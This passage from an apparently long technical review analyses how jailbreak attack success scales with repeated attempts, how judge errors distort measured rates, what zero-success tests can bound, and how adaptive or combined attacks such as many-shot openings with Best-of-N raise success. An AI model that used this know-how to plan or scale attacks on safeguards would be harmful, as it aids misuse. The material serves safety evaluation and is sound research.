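Biroli's fitted values suggest how large the shift should be. With Granite as judge, the smaller Qwen model's exponential fall should begin at about 100 attempts with 400 requests and at only about 200 with 40,000, a difference that would be easy to miss. For the larger Qwen model, whose requests vary much more in difficulty, the same increase in requests should move the start of the fall from about 11,000 attempts to about 100,000. The larger model is therefore a better choice for the experiment, although it needs more attempts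 per request. Biroli's subsets contained at most 400 requests, which isn't enough to rule out a minimum further down.

The judge could spoil this experiment. If it wrongly flags a fixed share of safe answers, every request has a minimum measured p, and adding requests won't remove it. Biroli's data had this problem. When people checked answers to the 20 hardest requests for the smaller model, almost all of the successes that only Granite had counted were false. The tester would need a stricter judge, or people to check the successes on the hardest requests.

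### How far the results apply

Both studies rely mainly on small open models, and Halder and colleagues base their claim about stronger models on one example. Their formula describes the limit of large N, so fitting it to a short curve may not recover the true μ. The text they add differs from the random changes in Best-of-N, so an exponential factor found under one attack may not appear under the other.

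Biroli's forecasts to 10,000 attempts cover two models from one family. A smaller experiment with the text changes from the original Best-of-N study gave a curve of the same general shape, with different fitted values, but used only 100 altered versions per request. The main experiment added noise to the models' internal representations, which outside attackers usually can't do to a closed model. The noise was strong enough that a single attempt on a typical request succeeded a few percent of the time by Granite's count, while many requests to the leading models of 2024 needed hundreds or thousands of attempts.

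Both models of the tail assume that every request eventually breaks. A log-normal p can be extremely small but never zero, and under the formula with an exponential factor, the share of unbroken requests falls toward zero even faster. With both judges required to agree, 43 of the 400 requests to the larger Qwen model were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. Under the log-normal fit, these requests are very hard to break, but the result is also possible if some of them have a p of exactly zero.

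## Judge errors and successes that do not repeat

The curves so far count every success the judge reports, including mistaken ones. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 adds almost nothing to the single-attempt ASR. But on a request that the model always refuses, the same judge has a 63% chance of raising at least one false flag within 1,000 attempts, and is almost certain to raise one within 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues note that if false flags are independent and occur at a rate f, the chance of at least one in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N, the same formula as for real successes.

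Judges also miss some harmful answers. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), which is about searching for correct answers, combines both errors in one formula. If the judge catches a share t of the harmful answers and flags a share f of the safe ones, one attempt produces a flag with probability

tp + f(1 − p)

If the judge misses nothing (t = 1), the chance that an attempt is not flagged is (1 − p)(1 − f). After N attempts, the measured surviving share is the true share multiplied by (1 − f)^N. The table applies this to the earlier Beta example.

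| Surviving share | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 26.4% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Measured, one false flag per 10,000 safe answers | 26.1% | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Measured, one false flag per 1,000 safe answers | 23.9% | 3.9% | 0.0002% |

With the worse judge, a tester would conclude that practically every request breaks within 10,000 attempts.

### Why late successes are less reliable

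False flags matter most on the hardest requests. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe answers, about 1% of its flags are false on a request with p = 0.1, about half at p = 0.001, and about 99% at p = 0.00001.

A success that comes only after many attempts is therefore more likely to be false, because needing that many attempts suggests that p is low. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this on mathematics problems by having human experts recheck solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts found that 28% of the solutions were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that did the same rechecking found fewer than half as many errors in most cases.

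The problem was known when Hughes and colleagues ran their experiments. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then tested that program more thoroughly. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves were free.

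### Missed successes

A judge that misses harmful answers has the opposite effect and lowers measured success. If it catches the same share t on every request, each p becomes tp, so the curve shifts toward more attempts but keeps its exponent. In the Beta example, if the judge misses 70% of harmful answers, 6.9% of requests would appear to survive 10,000 attempts, compared with the true 4.2%. At this budget, one false flag per 1,000 safe answers distorts the result far more.

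Stroebl and colleagues explain that if the checker rejects a correct answer, one can keep sampling until it accepts one. More sampling doesn't help if the judge misses every success on a particular request, for example because the harmful answers to it take an unusual form. The measured curve then levels off below 100%, although an attacker who reads the answers would notice the successes.

### Human review and the false plateau

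Hughes and colleagues tried to remove false flags in two steps. During the attack, automatic filters rejected flagged answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that mostly repeated the request, and answers in which the model only tried to decipher the scrambled text. People then read everything that passed the filters.

The attack stopped at the first flag, so rejecting a false flag on review could not restore the attempts that were never made. Suppose a request has a success probability p of 0.0001 per attempt and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. The first flag will almost certainly come within 10,000 attempts, but it will be genuine only 9% of the time. In the other 91% of cases, a person rejects the answer and the request counts as unbroken. The corrected ASR for such requests is therefore 9%, while making all 10,000 attempts would have broken 63% of them.

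This is how the review produced a false plateau in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Hughes and colleagues write that the flattening incorrectly suggests a limit, and they recommend resuming the attack where it stopped. Their published rates at the full budget are therefore more likely too low than too high, at least by their own standard of success.

Results that rely only on an automated judge can err much further in the other direction, overstating success. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, from several attacks on four open models. Of these, 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Of the attacks compared on the smallest model, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction for judge errors and the lowest after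 it.

Their rough correction multiplies the ASR by the share of flags that people confirmed, which is reasonable if each broken request has a single flagged answer. But if 22% of flags are genuine and a request has ten independent flags, at least one is genuine 92% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

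They also found that four other judges did little better than chance at separating harmful from harmless answers. That test used only answers that the first judge had already flagged, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge should recognize. It still shows that adding judges is a weak remedy, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that differed from the human labels.

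Asking the same judge repeatedly can even make the results worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which most wrong answers pass the judge three times out of four. A majority vote over many calls accepts all of these, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%.

### Two judges on the same answers

Biroli scored the same answers with two automated judges, Granite and HarmBench, then labeled 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged and 88% of those both flagged. But Granite caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one judge had flagged, while HarmBench caught only 30%.

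The table shows how much the measured level depends on the judge. The median p comes from the log-normal fits.

| | Granite | HarmBench | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, smaller Qwen model | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Median p, smaller model | 4.6% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Median p, larger model | 1.2% | 0.23% | 0.12% |
| Requests unbroken after 10,000 attempts, smaller model (of 400) | 0 | 5 | 39 |

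On a typical request, the larger of the two models looks safer with Granite as judge, but the smaller one looks safer with HarmBench. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed a similar case, in which two systems score 46% and 60% only because the judge makes different errors on each.

The log-normal forecasts beat the Beta fit under all three sets of labels, so the form of the fit holds when the judge changes. Granite's labels are weak support for this, because if 86% of its flags are false, a curve fitted to them mainly describes the judge's mistakes. The stricter labels are better evidence that harmful answers themselves follow the log-normal pattern.

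Strict labels have their own weakness. Of 96 labeled answers that both judges had passed as safe, three (3%) were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the 4 million answers in this run. If the 3% rate held for all of those, about 120,000 would be harmful, roughly four times as many as the two judges caught. The true single-attempt ASR would then be near 4%. That is close to Granite's figure, although Granite mostly flags the wrong answers. With only three cases, the 95% interval for the 3% rate runs from 1% to 9%.

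A tester who knows both error rates can correct an average. If q is the observed share of flagged answers, solving the earlier formula for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, using error rates estimated from human-labeled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that testers shouldn't assume the same error rates for different models without justification.

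The correction is of little use for the hardest requests. If the false-flag rate f is 0.001 and the true success rate p is 0.00001, the tester has to know f to within about 1% to detect p, which would take around 10 million labeled safe answers. The error rate also differs between requests. The single rate that best fitted Biroli's Granite data was 0.3%, but Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers to the 20 hardest requests. Reading the flagged answers is more practical, since a full run of 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests produces about 1,600 false flags at a rate of one per 1,000.

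### Successes that do not repeat

Even a genuine success may not repeat when the attacker resends the same input. Hughes and colleagues took inputs that had worked once and resent each one 100 times. On average, the inputs succeeded again about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These rates are too low for a reliable tool but high compared with those of new variations. For more than half of the requests, none of 100 new variations jailbroke Sonnet, whereas an input that had already worked succeeded again nearly half the time. The search therefore succeeds partly by finding better inputs and partly through luck in the model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the average rate rose only slightly, but most inputs worked either almost every time or almost never.

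Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter measure that counts a success only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p^k, compared with 1 − (1 − p)^k for at least one success.

In the Beta example, the jailbreak succeeds at least once in three attempts for 21% of requests, but all three times for only 0.9%. With many attempts, the at-least-once rate depends on the requests with p near 0 and the every-time rate depends on those with p near 1, so measuring one rate is little help in estimating the other.

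Monteuuis and colleagues applied the stricter rule to the judge's verdicts. With four attacks on open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. It therefore reflects changes in the judge's verdict on the same answer, and isn't evidence that the model's harmful answers fail to repeat. The resending test by Hughes and colleagues examines more directly whether those answers repeat.

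The right measure depends on the harm. When an attacker wants something they can save and reuse, such as instructions or working malicious code, it makes sense to count whether at least one attempt succeeds, because earlier refusals don't make the result less useful. Succeeding on every attempt matters when a failure would seriously set back the attack or can't be undone, as in an automated scam where one refusal in the middle of a conversation would alert the victim.

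Many tasks fall between these cases. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an input works 46% of the time at each step. Without retries, all ten steps succeed about 0.04% of the time. If the attacker can try each step up to ten times, and failures do no damage, all ten succeed 98% of the time.

### Whether the answers help an attacker

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be wrong. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete information as a success, and Schwinn and colleagues labeled an answer harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Biroli cut every answer off at 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), enough to show compliance but too short for most detailed instructions. These attack success rates are therefore closer to rates of compliance than of useful help.

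Because researchers can't easily test dangerous instructions, they measure accuracy on harmless questions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers of leading models shouldn't count on jailbreaks to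 make the answers much worse.

Their jailbreaks were fixed templates, and they reported the best of ten ways of asking, so the results don't measure the accuracy of the first answer that a random search finds. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can carry out a long project. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%.

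If the same share of compliant answers is accurate on every request, inaccuracy only shifts the curve to the right. An attacker who needs an accurate answer must make about 12 times as many attempts if 92% of compliant answers are wrong, but only slightly more if 8% are. This assumes that the attacker can recognize an accurate answer. Running a program may be enough to check it, but checking laboratory instructions can require expertise the attacker hoped to get from the model. If the model can't give an accurate answer, further attempts produce more compliant answers but no useful help.

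## What "no failure in B attempts" implies

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 independent attempts at one request and the model refuses every time. The observed success rate is zero, but if p were 0.0001, the model would still refuse all 10,000 attempts 37% of the time. The result therefore only gives an upper bound on p, above which so many refusals would be unlikely.

A request survives B attempts with probability (1 − p)^B, which falls below 5% once p exceeds

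1 − 0.05^(1/B) ≈ 3/B

If all B attempts fail, 3/B is a 95% upper bound on p, because with any higher p, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one success. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the formula, known as the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is about 0.03 after 100 failures and 0.0003 after 10,000.

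On its own, a run of B attempts with no success puts almost no limit on the chance that an attacker with the same budget will succeed, let alone one with a larger budget. The result is consistent with p being zero, in which case a second run of B attempts would never succeed, and with p being at the bound, in which case it would succeed 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance, the tester needs about 58.4N attempts without a success. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that means 584,000 attempts on a single request.

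If the judge recognizes only a share t of harmful answers, the bound rises to 3/(tB), or 10/B for a judge that catches 30% of them. The bound also applies only to attempts made in the same way as those tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, compared 309 harmful queries with 25 plain rewordings of each, none written as a jailbreak. On Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, the estimated p of one query was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the most successful rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording could not have detected the rewording's higher risk in any realistic number of attempts.

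### The average request and the worst request

If the tester makes B attempts on each of K requests and none succeeds, the average p over those requests is at most 3/(KB) with 95% confidence, but the highest p among them is only known to be at most 3/B. With 159 requests and 10,000 attempts on each, these bounds are about 2 in a million for the average and 3 in 10,000 for the highest.

One set of requests can reach both bounds at once, for example if 158 requests have a p of zero and the last has a p of 0.0003. A new run of 10,000 attempts per request would then break less than 1% of the set on average, but an attacker who made those 10,000 attempts on the last request would succeed 95% of the time.

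If some requests did break, 3/B is too low to bound p for all the survivors at once. Among 159 requests that each have a p of 3/B, about eight would survive B attempts by luck. For K requests, a 95% confidence bound that covers every survivor at once is roughly log(20K)/B, or 8/B when K is 159.

The bound on the average also covers only the tested requests. Suppose the 159 are a random sample from a larger population in which a share s of requests succeeds on every attempt. The sample misses all of these with probability (1 − s)^159, which stays above 5% until s reaches 1.9%, or about 3/K. So up to that share of the untested requests could break at the first attempt, however large B is. Only testing more requests can lower it.

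Kaur discusses a milder form of this problem. Test inputs often come in families built from one template, so their results are correlated. If each family has m inputs and the correlation within a family is ρ, then n inputs carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 25 inputs per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 inputs count as about 150. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found none that reported ρ.

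### Adding a prior

The 3/B bound does not distinguish between the values of p below it. If p is 0.00001, the chance of seeing 10,000 failed attempts in a row is about 90%, compared with 100% if p is zero, so the test barely separates the two. Yet an attacker with a million attempts would almost certainly succeed if p were 0.00001 and would never succeed if it were zero. The estimate of that attacker's chance of success therefore depends mostly on how common each kind of request was before the test began.

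The same difficulty arises in tests of a whole model. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful answers, 0.001 and 0.0005. If 520 inputs produce no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower are multiplied by only 0.77. For rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, reducing those odds by a factor of ten would take about 46,000 inputs with no harmful answers.

A test set on which some requests broke offers evidence about how common each p is. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that a request which survived B attempts also survives to N is the surviving share at N divided by the surviving share at B. Where the surviving share follows a power law with exponent b, this is

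(B/N)^b

Feng and colleagues use the same ratio to extend the curve for a whole test set from a measured point. For a single request, it gives the chance that a randomly chosen survivor remains unbroken after N total attempts, including the B already made. If N instead counts only a new attacker's attempts, the formula becomes (B/(B + N))^b. The table shows the chance that a survivor of B attempts has been broken by various total numbers of attempts.

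| Total attempts | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13% | 24% | 43% |
| 10B | 37% | 60% | 84% |
| 100B | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 1,000B | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |

With b = 0.4, increasing the number of attempts from B to 10B breaks about 60% of the requests that were not broken in the first B. This fraction depends only on the ratio of N to B, so a request that withstands 100 attempts is as likely to be broken in the next 900 as one that withstands 10,000 is in the next 90,000.

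The bound allowed a success rate of up to 95% in a second run of B attempts, but the formula that uses the prior gives 24% with b = 0.4. The 95% applies to a request with the highest p that the test did not rule out, while the 24% is an average over all requests that survived the test, many of which have a much lower p. A tester who wants to keep a new attacker's chance of success in N attempts to 5% needs about 7N failed attempts with the prior, instead of 58N with the bound alone.

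In the Best-of-N results of Hughes and colleagues on 2024 models, 29% of the requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts broke by 10,000 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% on GPT-4o and 66% on GPT-4o mini. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the resampling method probably overstates success at 1,000 attempts.

### Where the exponent has to come from

The survivors alone can't be used to estimate b, because they all have the same record of no successes. The information about b comes from the requests that broke, especially those that broke late. The estimators described earlier use all the counts, but a cruder method shows the logic. Under a power law, the share of survivors that breaks over the next tenfold increase in attempts equals the share that broke over the last one. If 40 requests survived 100 attempts and 12 of them broke by 1,000, about 30% of the remaining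 28 should break by 10,000. With only 40 requests, the 95% interval for that 30% is roughly 17% to 47%.

This works only if the survivors are the harder members of the same population as the requests that broke. The four populations compared earlier looked almost alike after 100 attempts, but they differ widely in how many of the requests that survive 10,000 attempts break by a million. If the tail follows a power law, 84% do. If the hardest requests have a p of zero, only 9% do. Practically all do if the tail is log-normal (where the exponent keeps rising) or if p has a minimum of 0.0001.

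The assumption is doubtful for real test sets. If most of the requests that broke concern fraud and most of the survivors concern biological weapons, which the developer trained the model much harder to refuse, then results on the fraud requests are a poor guide to the survivors. Some survivors may also be impossible to break with this attack, a case that Kazdan and colleagues exclude by assuming that every p is above zero.

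If no attempt succeeded on any request, the data can't determine b. The beta-binomial model then fits best as α approaches zero, which makes p nearly zero for every request and predicts no successes at any budget. This forecast results from a lack of information, so it isn't evidence of safety.

A test with no successes can be consistent with quite different results at larger numbers of attempts. Suppose 159 requests get 1,000 attempts each, and no request has a p above one in a million. If p follows a power law below that limit, the test will probably end without a success whether b is 0.4 (96% of the time) or 0.8 (93%). After 10 million attempts per request, however, 35% of requests would still have no success in the first case and 15% in the second.

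Using an exponent from another model or an older test doesn't solve the problem. Even if the tester knew that b was 0.4, the formula would predict that 60% of these requests break by 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is about 0.3%. The formula holds only once B reaches the power-law part of the curve. When no request has broken, the tester doesn't know whether that part begins at twice the tested budget or a million times it.

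### Measuring how close each input came

Anthropic warns that a jailbreak technique may fail thousands of times in a test and then work after a million attempts in the real world. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, published by Jones, Tong and other Anthropic researchers in February 2025, addresses the problem of tests that produce no successes. It measures how close each attempt came to succeeding, instead of recording only whether it succeeded.

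Two inputs may both get a refusal even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a trillion chance. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. It is the p for one exact wording, whereas the p of a Best-of-N attack is an average over all the wordings the attack might produce. If the highest elicitation probabilities among the tested inputs follow a pattern, a tester can extend that pattern to untested inputs.

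The method first takes m inputs from some source and measures the elicitation probability of each. It then converts every p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Next it takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the share of inputs that score higher. Let S(ψ) be that share. The method fits a straight line to its logarithm,

log S(ψ) = c − dψ

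where c and d are constants and d is positive. To forecast the highest score among n inputs, it finds the point on the line where S(ψ) = 1/n. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log(largest p among n inputs) ≈ A n^(−1/d)

with A = e^(−c/d). This has the same form as the Best-of-N curve, with the largest p in place of the ASR.

Suppose the largest p is typically one in a million among 100 inputs and one in 10,000 among 1,000 inputs. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in inputs, the largest p is about 0.002 among 10,000 inputs, 0.017 among 100,000 and 0.065 among a million. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

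The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families as the number of values grows. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls along a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues support choosing this family by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove that the family fits a given model and attack.

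### How accurate the forecasts were

In the misuse tests, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 inputs about each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, all from 2024. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a researcher can calculate directly from the model without sampling answers.

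The paper's introduction cites forecasts from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86% of which came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the worst-query tests, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. (Jones and colleagues call this baseline log-normal because it makes −log p log-normal, whereas in Biroli's model p itself is log-normal.) A low forecast is the more dangerous error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

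The average error was much larger than these shares suggest. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, it was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses amounted to less than 0.02 in absolute terms, but a factor of 50 would matter far more if the true value were 0.5.

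In a smaller test that was closer to what an attacker cares about, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 inputs and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about three for assuming that the largest p in the small sample would remain the largest. When no tested input had a p above 0.5 but a later one did, the forecasts correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

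The method also applies to a single request under repeated attack. In the misuse tests, all the inputs about one substance seek the same kind of information, so the chance that at least one of n inputs succeeds is the chance that an attacker gets that information within n attempts. Jones and colleagues forecast this aggregate risk from 1,000 inputs, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

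### When the highest scores mislead

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states the two assumptions on which the forecast depends. The line must stay straight far beyond the tested inputs, and the test must include the kinds of input that produce the highest scores in deployment. Suppose one input in a hundred million is of a kind that usually succeeds. A test with a million inputs will probably contain none of these, but ten billion inputs in deployment will contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test then come only from ordinary inputs.

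Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user messages that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which were open and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This behavior differs from giving dangerous instructions, but the result shows that developers can't rely on the forecast's tendency to overestimate in the original tests as a safety margin.

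They also explain why the forecast can be too high or too low. The usual way of assigning a rank to each of the ten highest scores makes the line slightly too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high. A heavier tail than the line assumes, or a rare type of input that the test missed, makes the forecast too low. Better statistics can correct the slope, but analyzing the tested inputs can't reveal a type that isn't among them. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60.

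Jones and colleagues also note that they extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, and that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which inputs were sampled. They assumed that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adjust their inputs in response to the model's answers. A company may be able to approximate ordinary use by sampling past traffic, but past traffic is a poor guide to new attacks.

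Measuring very small probabilities also takes many answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and could estimate a p of around 0.0001 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

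Their estimates also predicted the highest p among unseen queries well. But they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the same 309 queries into two groups, so nearly every query in the second group had other versions of itself in the first. The result is therefore weak evidence about new kinds of request.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) says that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment also loses precision when a behavior is rare enough. It proposes a method for estimating how often rare behaviors occur without access to a model's internals.

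### What a tester can certify

Most of these methods estimate p or put an upper bound on it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on p for one exact input. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a program can search through them, favoring those that look likely to turn harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The sum can't exceed the true p, however the program chose where to look. The method can therefore prove that a failure is possible even when ordinary sampling has produced only refusals, but it can't prove that an input is safe, because the program may have missed harmful answers.

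| Method | What it supports | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No success in B attempts on one request | p is at most 3/B, with 95% confidence | Independent attempts made in the same way, and a judge that misses nothing |
| No success in B attempts on each of K requests | Average p is at most 3/(KB), and the highest at most 3/B | The same conditions, and only for the tested requests |
| Survival formula, (B/N)^b | The average chance that a survivor lasts to N | An exponent from requests that broke, and survivors from the same population |
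| Jones and colleagues | A forecast of the largest p among n inputs | A straight tail, and new inputs from the same source |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A certain minimum for p on one input | Access to the model's probabilities, and a reliable judge |

Only the rule-of-three bounds give an upper limit on p without assuming a shape for the tail. The survival formula and the forecast by Jones and colleagues extrapolate further, but their errors can be large if the assumed shape is wrong. Nazeri and colleagues make the same criticism of such forecasts, which have no guarantee of accuracy.

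None of the methods limits how well the best possible input can work. The p of a random attack can be tiny even if some of its inputs always succeed. After 10,000 failures, as many as 3 in 10,000 of the attack's possible inputs could succeed every time. If the attack can generate a billion different inputs, up to 300,000 of them could always succeed, and an attacker who learns one of these from another source needs only one attempt. More sampling lowers this number but can't bring it to zero, and it doesn't test inputs that the attack never generates.

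A worst-case guarantee would need a proof that covers every input. Nazeri and colleagues write that existing techniques for formally verifying software don't readily apply to large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and outputs and the answers are random.

When a skilled attacker learns from earlier refusals, the messages aren't independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial rather than each message, even if the campaign contains a hundred messages. If that campaign fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next such campaign succeeds is 95%.

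## Attackers who change method, and other measures of effort

A fitted curve shows how the success of one attack grows if the attacker keeps doing what the tester did. But an attacker with a large budget can also learn from refusals, combine methods or switch to a new one. Since that attacker could still use the tested attack, an accurate forecast gives a minimum for what N attempts can achieve, and the best attack may achieve much more.

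A November 2026 test by FAR.AI shows how much a change of method can matter. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests sent directly. It complied with up to 99.4% when the researchers switched to a method that used the same short text every time.

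Resending the direct requests would have been a poor way to predict this result. If every request had a p of 0.003, reaching 99.4% would take about 1,700 attempts per request, and any other distribution with the same average p would take more. If the model always answered 0.3% of the requests and never answered the rest, no number of attempts would reach 99.4%.

### Learning from refusals

The earlier forecasts assume that p stays fixed for each request, so they don't cover attackers who learn from previous answers, as Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge.

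For an adaptive attacker, let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first failed, and so on. The chance that all N attempts fail is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N) ≈ e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N))

when these chances are small. Best-of-N ignores earlier answers, so every term is the same and the sum is pN.

Suppose instead that the attacker improves steadily, so that the second attempt is twice as likely to succeed as the first, the third three times as likely, and so on. If the first attempt has a chance of 0.0001, the attacker succeeds within 100 attempts about 40% of the time and within 200 about 87% of the time. If p stayed at 0.0001, those figures would be 1% and 2%.

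The sum in this example is about p₁N²/2, so N adaptive attempts are equivalent to roughly N²/2 independent ones. If the surviving share falls as k^(−b) after k independent attempts, it falls as N^(−2b) after N adaptive ones, so an exponent of 0.4 becomes 0.8 for the same requests and model. In Levi's model of correlated attempts, by contrast, N attempts are equivalent to fewer than N independent ones. A tester who measured the exponent with independent attempts would greatly underestimate this attacker's success at large N.

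The example assumes that the attacker improves equally fast on every request, which probably overstates how much the attacker learns. An attacker learns little from a model that gives the same short refusal every time, and such refusals may be most common on the hardest requests. Learning would then speed up success on the easier requests but have little effect on the hardest ones.

The Best-of-N study by Hughes and colleagues included an adaptive method called PrePAIR. GPT-4o writes an opening text, tries it on four harmful requests and revises it based on the results. The process stops when all four requests succeed or after 30 rounds. With text inputs, PrePAIR didn't work on the Claude models, so using earlier answers doesn't guarantee that an adaptive search will improve.

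### Switching and combining attacks

An attacker can also gain by switching between unrelated attacks. In the Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4), 10.6% of requests survive 1,000 attempts, and another 100 attempts of the same kind reduce this to 10.2%. Suppose the attacker instead switches to a second attack with the same distribution of p, and requests that are hard for the first attack are no harder than average for the second. Then 26.4% of the remaining requests, or 2.8% of the original set, survive 100 attempts with the new attack. The original attack would need about 28,000 attempts in total to reach 2.8%.

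If each request has the same p under both attacks, an attacker gains nothing by switching. Real pairs of attacks probably lie between these cases, and a curve for one attack can't show where. To find out, a tester has to run a second attack on the requests where the first one failed.

An attacker who doesn't know which of two attacks is better can alternate between them. This never takes more than about twice as many attempts as using the better one alone, so the attacker doesn't need to predict a reversal like the one Feng and colleagues found between random text changes and ADV-LLM.

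Combining attacks in a single input can help more. Adding a long opening, made up of 100 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed for an ASR of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. (Hughes and colleagues call this a 28-fold gain, but these figures give about 22.) The opening on its own produced an ASR of only 6.3%, and interpolating between the published results suggests that Best-of-N alone would have reached about 51% after 274 attempts.

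The final ASR gives some indication of whether the opening also helped with the hardest requests. According to the paper, the opening raised it by 20% on Sonnet, apparently meaning percentage points, so from about 74% to 94%. If the opening had only made each attempt 22 times as likely to succeed, 6,000 combined attempts would have been equivalent to about 130,000 ordinary ones. Extending the straight line through Sonnet's earlier results to 130,000 attempts gives an ASR of about 88%. The combined attack did better, so its advantage doesn't seem to have shrunk on the harder requests. This is only weak evidence, because it depends on extending the ordinary curve far beyond the measured range.

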